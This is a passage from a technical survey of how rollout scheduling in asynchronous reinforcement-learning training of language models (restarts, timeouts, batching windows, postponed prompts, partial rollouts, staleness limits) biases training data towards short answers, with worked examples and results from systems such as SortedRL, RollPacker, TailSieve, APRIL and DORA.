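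*RLAX* (2025) offers weak evidence in the other direction. It reports no deviation in the learning curves when a preempted run resumed from a checkpoint. But a few preemptions would hardly shift the length distribution, and the shift might not show up in a reward curve anyway. A better experiment would interrupt two otherwise identical runs at the same rate, restart the interrupted outputs in one and resume them in the other, and compare the lengths of answers to the same prompts.

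Resuming an agent requires more than a token log, because the agent may have edited files or started programs. Zhou and colleagues save the files and running processes together after an action, while the model is writing its next response, and pair them with the text up to that point. DeepSeek's first solution was to log commands and their results. The sandbox survived a preemption, and the system replayed the recorded results instead of executing the commands again, which could, for example, add the same line to a file twice.

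*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains how DeepSeek later changed this design. The program that controls the agent used to run on the preemptible GPU machines and stopped when they were preempted. It now runs elsewhere, and the system pauses it together with the sandbox until GPUs are available again.

A compromise with less overhead is to save progress after each tool call, as *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes. A failure then loses at most the current turn. Regenerating that turn still favours a short one, but a run with 300 quick turns is no longer at a disadvantage because of its total length. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before a single tool call gets little protection.

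### Timeouts and excluded runs

Some systems neither resume nor retry a failed run. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which covers agents that write code to complete tasks in the AppWorld test environment, handles failures according to their cause. If the agent causes a timeout, for example with an infinite loop, the run gets a reward of 0. If the server appears to be at fault, the trainer removes the run before computing the group's mean reward.

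That rule avoids penalising the agent for a broken server, but long runs have more time to encounter server faults, so the trainer will tend to exclude them more often. The developers didn't log how many runs they excluded and acknowledge that they can't measure the selection effect. They report that similar runs levelled off at a score of about 47 before the developers stabilised the servers, and reached 73–74 afterwards. That improvement may well justify some exclusion bias, although they can't say how much of it came from fewer false failures.

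In the same team's software-engineering experiments, a run that exceeds its 90-minute limit earns −0.2, while one that submits a wrong patch in time earns 0. The penalty discourages endless loops, but it also scores a slow run that was about to succeed below a quick failure. *ClawGym II* (2026) also describes a clock-time limit, under which a slow server can cause an otherwise acceptable run to time out. Retrying every timed-out run would avoid the penalty but create a stronger form of the restart bias, because the system would keep sampling until a run finished within the limit, and no slower run would reach the trainer.

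## Start-up and ordering effects in asynchronous training

An asynchronous system can keep every generation, resume all the interrupted ones and still begin by training on short outputs. The first generations in a run all start together, so the short ones finish first. If the system eventually trains on everything it starts, the imbalance is temporary. The early batches may still teach the model something wrong, and developers have found several ways to balance their mix of lengths.

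### Why the first batches are short

Suppose a system has 100 slots, each of which generates one output at a time and starts another when that one finishes. Each output is equally likely to need 1,000 or 10,000 tokens, and every slot runs at the same speed.

About 50 of the first outputs are short and finish once each slot has generated 1,000 tokens. Half of their replacements are also short, so another 25 finish after 2,000 tokens, then 12 or 13, and so on. By the 10,000-token mark, when the first long outputs finish, about 100 short ones have finished and nearly every slot holds a long output. The long ones then arrive in a burst, freeing their slots for another wave of short ones.

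| Completed outputs | Expected number of long ones |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 |
| 101–200 | 75 |
| 201–300 | 26 |
| 301–400 | 68 |
| 401–500 | 34 |

The waves die down, and in the long run half of the completed outputs are long, because half of the outputs that start are long and all of them finish. Long outputs take ten times as long, so on average about 91 of the 100 slots hold a long output and 9 hold a short one. Since equal numbers of each have started, the short ones are ahead by 91 − 9 = 82 completions. This lead doesn't grow, so the share of long outputs rises from about 46% of the first 1,000 completed outputs to 49.6% of the first 10,000. In a system that cancels slow outputs, as T1 does, the shortfall of long outputs grows with every batch.

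The tenfold gap is realistic, since Hu and colleagues measured a larger one between the median output and the 99th percentile. But far fewer than half of real outputs are that long, and a smoother spread of lengths would also flatten the waves. The argument also depends on the policy's length distribution staying the same. If outputs grow longer during training, the completed ones will be shorter on average than those the current policy would produce. If a run restarts with empty slots, it goes through the start-up phase again.

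The number of updates the start-up phase affects depends on the number of slots relative to the batch size. A lead of 82 short outputs is a small part of a batch of 512, but it fills more than two batches of 32. The staleness limit that Fu and colleagues use in AReaL caps the lead, because the system can have at most η + 1 batches of outputs that it has started but not yet trained on. A higher limit allows a longer start-up phase.

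Training on groups changes this, because a group is complete only when its slowest answer is. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) shows that answers to the same prompt vary widely in length during GRPO training. With the odds in the example, only one in 256 groups of eight answers contains no long answer. Nearly all groups therefore wait for a long answer, so the first batch arrives late but has about the right mix of short and long answers. If length depends on the prompt, with easy prompts getting only short answers and hard prompts only long ones, whole groups finish early or late, as single outputs do in the example, and the first batches consist of easy prompts.

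Some developers avoid groups so that they don't have to wait for every answer in a group to finish. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a method that samples one answer per prompt and submits each answer as soon as it finishes. This removes the delay, but also the protection that groups give against a first batch of mostly short answers.

### Deciding when to start new prompts

The waves in the example come from starting many outputs at once, so it matters how a system refills its slots. DeepSeek (2026) tried three refill rules while building the training system for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

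Under the first rule, the system started several extra batches at the beginning and added a full batch after each update. The training metrics oscillated severely, and DeepSeek's engineers concluded that a whole batch was too large a unit to add at once. They don't explain the oscillation further, but the example suggests that it happened because the short answers in each new batch arrive together and the long ones arrive later.

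They then tried starting a new prompt whenever a group finished, but generation kept stalling on the slowest answers in each group. With 12 groups of eight and the lengths from the example, about 48 of the 96 answers would finish after 1,000 tokens. Hardly any group would be complete, so the slots of the finished answers would sit idle until the long answers finished.

The adopted rule counts finished answers regardless of group. When the count reaches the number of answers the next prompt needs, the system starts that prompt. The 48 finished answers would immediately make room for six new prompts, and at most seven slots would ever be waiting for a prompt.

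This keeps the number of active generations steady, but short answers still finish first. DeepSeek reports that these answers dominate the initial training batches and describes two remedies.

One way to control the mix of training data is to limit how many generations from each dataset can run at once. A dataset delivers answers at a rate equal to its number of slots for simultaneous generations divided by the average time per answer. Suppose maths answers take one minute and coding answers take ten. With 55 slots each, maths would deliver 55 answers per minute and coding 5.5, so coding would make up only 9% of the training data for as long as the limits stayed the same. With 10 slots for maths and 100 for coding, each would deliver ten per minute. Badly chosen limits can therefore make a temporary imbalance permanent, and even good limits need adjusting when answer lengths change. DeepSeek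 adjusts them during the final stage of training, in which the model learns from more than 40 teacher models.

The limits are an indirect remedy. They can't make the first coding answers arrive in less than ten minutes, and they don't affect the balance between short and long answers within one dataset.

The other remedy is to discard short answers that finish early, until the mix of lengths approaches its long-run state. In the 100-slot example, discarding the first 100 completed answers would leave the next 200 almost evenly split between short and long, although the first 50 of those would all be long. The discarded answers would contain only about a tenth of the tokens generated by then. The system has to stop discarding once the start-up phase is over, or it will create a bias towards long answers.

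DeepSeek says that this prevents the model from overfitting to very short outputs, but doesn't compare runs with and without it. The final model's answer lengths don't show whether it does either, because the reward also penalizes long reasoning.

### Filling a buffer and sampling across lengths

The Korean company Upstage delayed the first update when it trained a 250-billion-parameter model in a fully asynchronous system, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its engineers worried that using outputs in the order they finish would skew the first batches towards short outputs, and that the model might learn a spurious link between length and reward.

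Before the first update, their system generates N times as many outputs as a batch needs and stores them in a buffer, which gives long outputs time to finish. For each update, it sorts the buffer by length, divides it into bins and draws one output from each. With 128 outputs in the buffer and a batch size of 32, this would mean 32 bins of four outputs. (Upstage gives the buffer size divided by the batch size as the number of bins, but one draw per bin fills the batch only if that is the number of outputs in each bin.)

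Drawing at random from the same buffer would give the right mix on average, but individual batches would vary. If half the outputs in the buffer were long, a random batch of 32 would typically miss an even split by about two. The bins remove nearly all of this variation.

A binned batch reproduces the length distribution of the buffer, which may differ from the policy's. If the 100-slot system stopped to train after three batches of 32, its buffer, and therefore every bin, would contain only short outputs. After four batches, about 22% of the outputs would be long, and after 25, about 45%. The right N therefore depends on how many outputs the system generates at once. Upstage does not give a value for N or a comparison with a run that skips this step.

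The drawback of a large N is that the initial policy produces the whole stockpile, and some of it has to wait through many updates. Within each bin, the system therefore takes the stalest output first, before it becomes too old to use under Upstage's staleness rule. This ordering matters most for long outputs.

### A window on the queue

The Chinese company MiniMax controls the order in which the trainer takes finished tasks when training its MiniMax-M2 models, whose agent tasks take anywhere from seconds to hours (MiniMax, 2026). If the trainer takes tasks strictly in the order they started, the mix of tasks stays intact, but one slow task delays all the tasks behind it. Taking whichever tasks finish first keeps the trainer busy, but MiniMax reports that short, easy tasks then dominate the early batches and hard ones cluster in later batches, which makes the gradient oscillate and the training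 unstable.

MiniMax's compromise is a sliding window over the queue. Tasks are queued in the order they started, and the trainer may take any finished task among the first W, which the window covers. MiniMax gives the example of a W 0.3 times the length of the queue. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), an earlier post about the same system, states explicitly that the trainer can't take a task beyond the window even if it has finished. The window moves forward only when the trainer has taken the task at the front of the window.

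Here is how this works for a queue of ten tasks that all start together, with a window of three and a batch size of five. The tasks take these times:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

1. The window covers tasks 1 to 3. After one minute the trainer takes task 2. Tasks 7 and 8 have also finished, but they are outside the window.
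2. After three minutes it takes task 1. Since it already has task 2, the window now starts at task 3 and covers tasks 3 to 5. Task 5 has finished, so the trainer takes it too.
3. After four minutes it takes task 3, and the window moves to tasks 4 to 6. After five minutes it takes task 6, which completes the first batch without task 4.
4. The window can't move past task 4, so the trainer has to wait until minute 10, although tasks 7, 8 and 10 finished long ago. It then takes task 4 and those three. Task 9 completes the second batch at minute 12.

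| Rule | First batch ready | Average task time, first batch | Average task time, second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever finishes first | Minute 2 | 1.4 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| Window of three | Minute 5 | 3.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Strict order | Minute 10 | 4.0 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

All three rules train on the same ten tasks by minute 12. The window reduces some of the early speed but produces a more even mix.

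With a window of W tasks, at most W − 1 later tasks can overtake a slow one. How balanced the batches are depends as much on the batch size as on the window's share of the queue. If the queue holds 1,000 tasks, the window 300 and each batch 100, the first batch could still consist of the fastest 100 tasks in the window.

MiniMax reports that a window of 0.3 keeps the data close to strict order and substantially reduces idle time. It publishes no training curves for the alternatives, so its explanation of the instability rests on engineering judgment rather than a controlled comparison. DeepSeek saw oscillations when it added whole batches, which gives the explanation some support because short and long answers would have arrived in waves there too.

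### Scheduling by predicted length

With a rough estimate of each answer's length, a system could plan the order before generating anything. *TailSieve* lists several systems that try to predict length. StreamRL trains a model to rank prompts by expected answer length, Seer uses the lengths of other answers to the same prompt, and Libra estimates an agent's remaining work from what its tools return.

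Scheduling prompts by expected answer length can also make the ordering problem worse. Grouping prompts with similar expected lengths is efficient because the answers in a group finish at about the same time. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues tested sorting prompts this way and working through them from short to long in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Using 39,000 recorded answers, they measured how much the number of tokens varied from one stretch of the schedule to the next.

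| Order of the work | Variation in tokens per stretch (standard deviation ÷ mean) | Heaviest stretch ÷ lightest |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.103 | 1.68 |
| Short to long | 0.403 | 9.88 |
| Similar lengths grouped, groups shuffled | 0.162 | 2.39 |
| Similar lengths grouped, load balanced | 0.070 | 1.39 |

With the short-to-long order, finished answers pile up early in the run, and later the trainer has too few. The balanced schedule keeps prompts of similar length together on each machine but mixes short and long groups over time. In a test with real generation and simulated training, it reduced the average time per update from 188 to 178 seconds.

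The predictions don't have to be very accurate. Chikhi and colleagues' predictors put roughly 72–82% of pairs of prompts in the right order, depending on the model. The team made the predictions once, before training, and average answer length changed by only 1.6% in their main run. A run whose answers grew several times longer would be a harder test of the method. A single prediction per prompt also can't capture how much the answers to that prompt differ in length.

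Equal numbers of tokens don't guarantee the same mix of lengths, since ten medium answers can contain as many tokens as five short and five long ones. The learning test also covered only 30 updates on maze problems. The complete system showed no visible loss compared with a synchronous one, but such a short test is weak evidence about the effect of ordering in a long run.

### Training on short answers first, on purpose

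Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *SortedRL* and deliberately let short answers go first. They regard the resulting order as a small curriculum, in which the model practises on easier problems before harder ones. Their system observes which answers finish first rather than predicting lengths, because they argue that predictors generalise poorly and that the model keeps changing during training.

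SortedRL gives the inference engine more prompts than it can handle at once. When enough answers are ready, it stops generation, updates the model on the finished answers and resumes generation with the updated model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this alone would bias the system towards short answers, so they load prompts in fixed pools. The system doesn't load new prompts until it has trained on an answer to every prompt in the current pool. Within each pool, the batches start with short answers and end with long ones.

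In its "partial" mode, the system keeps the text of unfinished answers and continues from there. In its "on-policy" mode, it discards the text and starts the prompt again with the updated model, so it has the bias towards short answers that comes from restarting interrupted generations.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. The on-policy mode reached the same score as ordinary training with about 41% fewer samples. It also began to produce long answers 150 steps earlier, so training on short answers first didn't keep the model's answers short. In the partial mode, answers grew explosively and performance collapsed and never recovered.

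They also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition maths. After 600 updates, it scored as follows (in per cent):

| Test | Ordinary training | SortedRL, on-policy | SortedRL, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.15 | 91.96 | 93.56 |
| MATH500 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| Minerva | 29.04 | 30.88 | 30.15 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.51 | 47.77 | 43.77 |
| AIME 2024 | 19.69 | 23.33 | 20.83 |
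| AMC 2023 | 63.13 | 69.84 | 63.05 |

The on-policy mode did better on five of the six tests. It did worse on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems and the easiest of the six. The headline gain of 18.4% on AIME is relative, and the absolute gain is 3.6 percentage points, or about one more problem out of 30.

In a separate speed test, the idle share of generation capacity fell from 74% to 5.8% in the on-policy mode and to 3.4% in the partial mode. Output per second rose by 7.6% in the on-policy mode and by 39.5% in the partial mode. The on-policy mode probably gained so little speed because it discards unfinished text.

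### What separates a useful order from a harmful one

MiniMax says that training on short answers first causes instability, while Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say it speeds up learning. Their systems differ less than this suggests, because both limit how far short answers can get ahead, MiniMax's with the window and SortedRL with the pool.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used the logic puzzles to test how much this limit matters. When they removed the pools and kept taking the first answers to finish, the validation score levelled off below 1, while ordinary training eventually reached about 2. Their main runs used pools of four batches. With two batches per pool, the model learned about as fast as in ordinary training, and with eight it did clearly worse. Training failed with an unlimited pool, from which the trainer received only short answers.

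This is the best direct evidence that favouring fast answers can ruin a run. It applies more to systems that never catch up on their long answers than to a short start-up phase. Still, the failure with eight batches shows that a long stretch of short answers can do damage even if the long ones eventually arrive.

The benefits of sorting are harder to explain. One possible explanation is that sorting creates an easy-to-hard curriculum, but Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found little support for the value of such curricula in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and knights-and-knaves puzzles, comparing random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules. With the same number of updates, no schedule consistently beat random order on harder, unseen problems, and answer lengths were nearly the same across schedules.

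Mordig and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict SortedRL's. They kept each difficulty level for at least a full pass through the data, whereas SortedRL goes from short to long responses every few batches. They also concentrated on final accuracy, and acknowledge that a curriculum might affect learning speed, which was SortedRL's advantage on the puzzles.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that the order of training problems affects which kinds a model improves on. Training from easy to hard favoured hard problems, and the reverse order favoured easy ones, so the most recent training seems to matter most. Uniform mixing did better overall than either order. If recent training does matter most, that is mildly reassuring about the start-up phase, since a run that begins with short answers later settles into the normal mix.

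Fresher data may also explain some of the gains, apart from the order. In the maths experiment, ordinary training generated 512 answers and then made four updates from them, so the later updates used stale answers. SortedRL's on-policy mode generated new answers for each update. On three of the six tests, scores across all three methods rose as the data got fresher. On the puzzles, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tried generating all the answers in a pool first and then sorting them. The model learned more slowly than with SortedRL, so sorting stale answers wasn't enough to match it.

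On the puzzles, both methods generated new answers for every update, so freshness can't explain the advantage over ordinary training, but the baseline might. Reinforce++, the training method used there, subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch from each answer's reward, so sorting by length changes which answers are compared. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues mention this as a contributing factor, and a small calculation shows that it can help or hurt.

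In an example batch, half the answers are short answers to easy puzzles, 80% correct, and half are long answers to hard puzzles, 40% correct. The mean reward is 0.6, which is too low a baseline for the easy puzzles and too high for the hard ones. If the trainer puts the two groups in separate batches, the baselines become 0.8 and 0.4, which match the puzzles' success rates. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of noise in the update, falls from 0.24 to 0.20. The average direction of the update stays the same because the baseline depends only on the puzzle.

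Suppose instead that the short and long answers are attempts at the same puzzle, and that long attempts succeed more often. Sorting again gives each batch a baseline equal to its own success rate, but here that removes the comparison that would have taught the model to prefer long attempts. In the earlier two-length example, the push towards long outputs would fall from 0.10 to zero.

Sorting by length therefore helps to the extent that length reflects the difficulty of the prompt, and hurts to the extent that it reflects a choice between ways of answering. Length probably reflected both in the SortedRL experiment, since the puzzles involved three to seven characters and the model answered each one eight times. GRPO computes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt, so sorting complete groups would have neither effect.

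## Finishing long generations later instead of discarding them

A training system can leave its slowest answers out of an update and still learn from them by returning to them later. It can either restart the answer from the beginning in a later round or pause it and continue after the update. Restarting ensures that the whole answer comes from the current policy, but the new answer may be shorter than the one it replaces. Continuing preserves the long answer, but its early tokens come from an older policy.

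### Postponing slow prompts

RollPacker, a synchronous system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, alternates between short and long rounds. In its main experiments, each update needs 128 prompts with eight answers each. A short round starts 160 prompts with ten answers each and ends when 128 of the prompts have eight finished answers. The other 32 prompts go into a queue. After four short rounds, the queue holds 128 prompts, and the system runs a long round. The model answers the queued prompts from scratch, eight times each, and the trainer waits for all the answers.

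According to *RollPacker*, this reorders the prompts without altering the underlying distribution of samples. All the prompts eventually reach the trainer, so their distribution is unchanged. But a short round permanently discards the two slowest of every ten answers to the prompts it keeps, which does change the distribution of answers. Hu and colleagues object that RollPacker discards valuable long outputs, which is true of these answers but not of the queued prompts.

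Generating ten answers to a prompt and dropping the last two to finish can remove nearly all the long ones if they are rare. If each answer has a 10% chance of being long, only about 1% of the eight kept will be long on average. If the chance is 50%, about 38% of those kept will be long.

*RollPacker* reports how much each kind of oversampling contributes to speed. The table gives the average generation time per round, in seconds, for three length caps:

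| Extra work in short rounds | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 277 | 673 |
| 25% more answers per prompt | 71 | 232 | 655 |
| 25% more prompts | 72 | 169 | 259 |
| Both | 47 | 88 | 170 |

At the highest cap, postponing slow prompts achieves more than 80% of the total saving without dropping any answers within a group. A developer worried about length bias could skip the extra answers at that cap and lose fairly little of the speedup, but skipping them at the lowest cap would lose most of it.

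With all its optimisations, RollPacker trained 2.03, 2.22 and 2.56 times as fast as veRL, a widely used training library, on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The alternating rounds alone gave speedups of 1.30, 1.48 and 2.21 times. Average validation scores stayed close to veRL's over about 80 updates and rose slightly faster at first, which the developers tentatively attribute to more balanced lengths within each batch. This suggests that the method doesn't reduce accuracy, but the developers don't compare the lengths of the trained models' answers.

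TailSieve, from Alibaba's Qwen unit, postpones fewer prompts and never drops an answer from a group it keeps. An update needs 64 groups of eight answers. The system starts 64 new groups and uses reserved machines to rerun the few groups it postponed in the previous step. If it postponed four, the update uses those four and the first 60 new groups to finish. The system deletes the text of the four slowest new groups and reruns their prompts in the next step, under the updated policy.

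This saves time because a chip produces each answer's tokens faster when it handles fewer answers at once. A controller adjusts the number of postponed groups and reserved machines until both sets of machines finish at about the same time. In a test with a 35-billion-parameter model, it settled on postponing four groups. *TailSieve* reports that generation was 1.11 to 1.67 times as fast as with an even spread of groups over the machines. The speedup reached 2.59 times with speculative decoding, in which a drafting method that takes little compute proposes several tokens and the model checks them together.

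TailSieve mixes a few slow prompts into every update, while RollPacker concentrates them in one update out of five.

### When the second attempt is shorter

An appendix to *TailSieve* proves that the method's batches have the same expected length distribution as ordinary ones if four conditions hold. The policy, the prompt distribution and the number of postponed groups must all stay constant, and the decision to postpone a group must depend only on its prompt, not on the model's answers.

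The system splits each set of new prompts into a quick part and a slow part. Each update combines the quick part of the current set with the slow part of the previous one. Because the two sets are statistically alike, the previous slow part can replace the current one, and the combination is equivalent to one complete set.

The last condition doesn't hold exactly in practice, because TailSieve postpones a group when its answers run long on the first attempt. Some of the postponed prompts nearly always produce long answers, but others did so by chance and will usually produce shorter ones on the second attempt.

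Suppose the trainer needs one answer per prompt, an answer is long with probability p, and the system postpones every long one. The trainer uses the first answer if it is short. Otherwise the model tries again, and the second answer is long with probability p. The trainer therefore receives a long answer with probability p × p = p². For p = 0.5, the share of long answers falls from 50% to 25%. In the earlier two-length example, with the batch mean as the baseline, the push towards long answers would drop from 0.10 to 0.075.

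This is milder than restarting after failures, where the system may redraw many times. TailSieve accepts whatever the second attempt produces, so a long answer can still be accepted.

The appendix gives a general formula for the error. For a fixed policy and any range of lengths A, it comes to

(expected share of A in the batch) − (policy's share of A) = − E[ Cov(Z, 1{L ∈ A} | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, L is the length of an answer, and Z is 1 if the system postpones the answer and 0 otherwise. The indicator 1{L ∈ A} is 1 if the length is in A and 0 otherwise. The covariance measures whether, for the same prompt, the system is more likely to postpone answers with lengths in A. If length depends only on the prompt, the covariance is zero and the claim holds. In the example above, A is the long answers and Z is 1 exactly when the answer is long, so the covariance is p − p² and the share falls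 from p to p². When the policy changes during training, a second term accounts for changes in which prompts the system postpones. *TailSieve* bounds the total error in terms of these two effects but doesn't estimate the size of either.

Real groups of eight reduce the bias for two reasons. A group may be slow because of a single answer, so postponing it also redraws short answers, which sometimes become long. And the system postpones only a small fraction of the groups. If f is that fraction, p is the usual share of long answers and h is their share in the postponed groups, then for prompts that are all alike the new share is

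p − f · (h − p)

Suppose every answer has a 10% chance of being long. In groups with at least one long answer, 17.6% of answers are then long on average. Postponing four of these groups out of a total of 64 groups lowers the share of long answers among the remaining groups only from 10% to 9.5%.

The next table shows the same calculation for RollPacker under two extreme workloads. Each short round has 160 prompts with ten answers per prompt. In the first workload, a tenth of the prompts always lead to long answers and the rest never do. In the second, every answer has a 10% chance of being long, regardless of the prompt.

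| Collection rule | Long share if length depends only on the prompt | Long share if length depends only on chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for everything | 10% | 10% |
| TailSieve, four of 64 groups postponed | 10% | 9.5% |
| RollPacker without extra answers | 10% | 8.5% |
| RollPacker | 10% | 2.0% |

RollPacker's share is so low in the last column because about 93% of prompts have at least eight short answers out of ten. Short rounds fill up without any long answers, and only the long round, which is one round in five, contains the usual 10%. Here, dropping answers does much more harm than postponing prompts. A real workload falls somewhere between the two columns, and its position determines how far RollPacker departs from the policy's distribution.

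### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

TailSieve's developers collected eight answers to each of 64 maths prompts at several points during training, then split the variance in answer length by source.

| Source of variation | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompt it was | 64.8% | 77.8% |
| Chance differences between answers | 26.1% | 20.3% |
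| Stage of training | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| Prompts changing differently over training | 6.9% | 1.95% |

Slow prompts also tended to stay slow. The developers took the seven prompts with the longest average answers at one point in training and compared each with prompts outside that group at the next point. The prompt from the slow group still had the longer average answer in about 96–98% of these pairs.

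*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that answer lengths in a training batch had a standard deviation of roughly 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Among answers to the same prompt, the standard deviation was typically below 1,500 tokens with GRPO and below 2,400 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out groups whose answers all earn the same reward. Squaring the ratio of the same-prompt figure to the batch figure suggests that chance differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for up to about 12% of the variance in length with GRPO and 32% with DAPO. This independent measurement is in line with TailSieve's 20–26%.

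Length therefore depends mostly on the prompt in these experiments, which favours the postponing systems. But the prompt leaves a fifth to a quarter of the variance unexplained, which is enough to matter. Averaging over eight answers also makes length look more predictable than a group's finishing time, which depends on the slowest answer and so varies much more by chance. TailSieve's models ran with their "thinking" mode off, and models that write long chains of reasoning may vary more from one attempt to the next.

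*TailSieve* also compares the average lengths of the groups that reached the trainer under its own scheduling and under ordinary scheduling. For each of four models, the share of groups with an average below any given length differed by at most 5.3 percentage points between the two.

That result is consistent with no bias, but it is too coarse to rule out a small one. Each curve contains only 192 groups. If the two sets of groups were unrelated, chance would typically produce a gap of 8 or 9 points, although the shared prompts should reduce this. Postponing four groups in 64 also replaces only 6.25% of the batch, so it can't shift the expected share of any length range by more than 6.25 points. A gap below 5.3 points was therefore likely whether or not second attempts were shorter. Averaging over each group also hides changes in individual answers.

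The developers trained the two smaller models for 30 updates with and without TailSieve. Rewards and average lengths followed similar curves. Final scores were slightly higher with TailSieve on GSM8K and mixed on two years of AIME competition problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, they were lower in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.2 points:

| Model | Ordinary scheduling | TailSieve | TailSieve with speculative decoding |
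|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 76.2 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 88.8 | 87.4 | 86.6 |

These gaps could easily be noise, since they amount to 7–11 questions and each setting had only one training run. Still, 30 updates at a low learning rate are too few for a small bias to accumulate. The reward also subtracted points from answers longer than 8,192 tokens, so the experiment was not a neutral test of how length changes.

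A scheduler could remove most of the remaining bias by choosing which prompts to treat as slow before generation starts, for example based on the lengths of their answers in the previous epoch. The choice would then not depend on the new answers, so the covariance in the appendix would be zero. The system would lose some of the speed, because it would have to wait for any unexpectedly long answers to prompts it had classed as quick.

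### Pausing an answer and continuing it

A partial rollout keeps the text of an unfinished answer instead of discarding it. *RollPacker* credits the idea to Kimi, the model family from the Chinese company Moonshot.

APRIL builds a whole collection rule around partial rollouts. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, an update needs 32 prompts with eight answers each, and the system starts 64. It works as follows:

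1. The model answers all 64 prompts at once, which makes 512 answers in progress.
2. When 32 prompts have all eight of their answers, the system stops generating and trains on those 256 answers.
3. It stores the text of the unfinished answers. If a prompt has some finished answers, these wait in the buffer for the rest of their group.
4. After the update, the new policy first continues the stored answers. New prompts start only once these are running again.

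Short answers still finish first, but no answer is discarded or restarted. Pauses depend on elapsed time, whatever an answer's content, so they don't select against long answers as redrawing does. The limit on the number of prompts in progress also limits how far ahead quick prompts can get, as in the start-up phase of any asynchronous system.

The drawback is that long answers come from a mixture of policies. About 40% of the tokens in a typical batch came from earlier policies, although no answer needed more than five policy versions. Suppose an answer pauses after 10,000 tokens and the next policy writes another 5,000. Neither policy would necessarily have written the whole answer itself, so the answer's probability under the current policy only roughly reflects how it was generated. Short answers usually avoid this problem because they finish under a single policy.

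Zhou and colleagues trained two models on three sets of maths problems, with two training methods. They compared each run with ordinary synchronous training:

| Model and method | Tokens generated per second | AIME 2024 score, DAPO-Math-17k | AIME 2024 score, DeepScaleR | AIME 2024 score, DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GRPO | +31.3% | +0.6 | +1.1 | +8.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, DAPO | +10.8% | −0.1 | +1.2 | +12.8 |
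| 8 billion parameters, GRPO | +36.9% | +0.4 | −0.7 | +2.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, DAPO | +9.1% | +0.7 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

(The last three columns name the training set and give the change in percentage points.)

The average gain in accuracy is 2.1 points, but two runs account for most of it, and the other ten average only 0.4 points. In several runs without APRIL, answers suddenly grew until all of them hit the length cap, and scores fell. Such a collapse may explain the two large gains. Overall, APRIL was faster and did not visibly reduce accuracy.

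None of the APRIL runs showed this sudden growth. Zhou and colleagues suggest that slightly stale data acts as a regulariser, which keeps the policy from drifting into extremely long answers. That may be right, but anything that weakened the training signal from long answers would also slow growth in length, so the absence of sudden growth doesn't show that APRIL is free of bias against long answers.

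Partial rollouts also require some extra computation. The KV cache of an unfinished answer was computed with the old weights, so the system has to rebuild it from the stored text after every update until the answer is finished. The work grows with the length of the answer.

### Keeping old policies running

Meituan's DORA system lets each answer finish under the policy that started it, which avoids both the mixture of policies and the repeated processing. After an update, some machines switch to the new weights and begin new prompts, while others keep the old weights until their remaining answers are done. The trainer takes answers as they finish and corrects for staleness by reweighting each one against the single policy that generated it.

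On its own, this leaves machines underused, because an old policy may have only one or two answers left. A central scheduler groups unfinished answers on fewer machines and gives the freed machines to the newest policy. The weights used to generate an answer never change, so its KV cache stays valid and can move with it. In a test by Hu and colleagues, reusing the cache reduced average generation time from 183 to 166 seconds. Moving and rebalancing took about 4% of total time on both 64 and 128 chips.

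They compared DORA with other systems on a 32-billion-parameter model. On 64 chips, the part of each step in which the trainer had to wait for generation shrank from 14.9 minutes in synchronous training to 1.8. The gain for training as a whole was smaller:

| Chips | Throughput relative to synchronous training | Throughput relative to partial rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.65× | 1.17× |
| 128 | 2.12× | 1.11× |

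Partial rollouts thus also provide most of the benefit over synchronous training. DORA is more complex, but it adds another 11–17% and generates each answer with a single policy. In Meituan's production training of a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, generation was 3.6 times as fast as in synchronous training for mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast for agents, whose generations are longer and more uneven.

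To check the effect on learning, Hu and colleagues compared average training rewards over 100 updates for synchronous training and for DORA with staleness limits of one and three updates. Both DORA versions stayed close to synchronous training, but the one with a limit of three improved moderately more slowly. The researchers conclude that staleness needs a limit.

This is evidence that keeping old answers slows learning, although the comparison doesn't show how the slowdown varies with length. In DORA, the stalest answers are mostly the longest, so the average slowdown could hide a larger one on problems that need long reasoning. Average reward per update also doesn't account for how long each update takes, so a run that improves more slowly per update can still improve faster per hour.

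DORA enforces its limit by waiting for the oldest policy version to finish all its answers before moving on to a version that would exceed the limit. One extremely long answer can therefore delay training, but the trainer still receives it.

### How staleness limits bring the bias back

Many systems discard answers that have become too old instead of waiting. Long answers span more model updates, so a limit on age also limits length, even if the system preserves every unfinished answer until it reaches the age limit.

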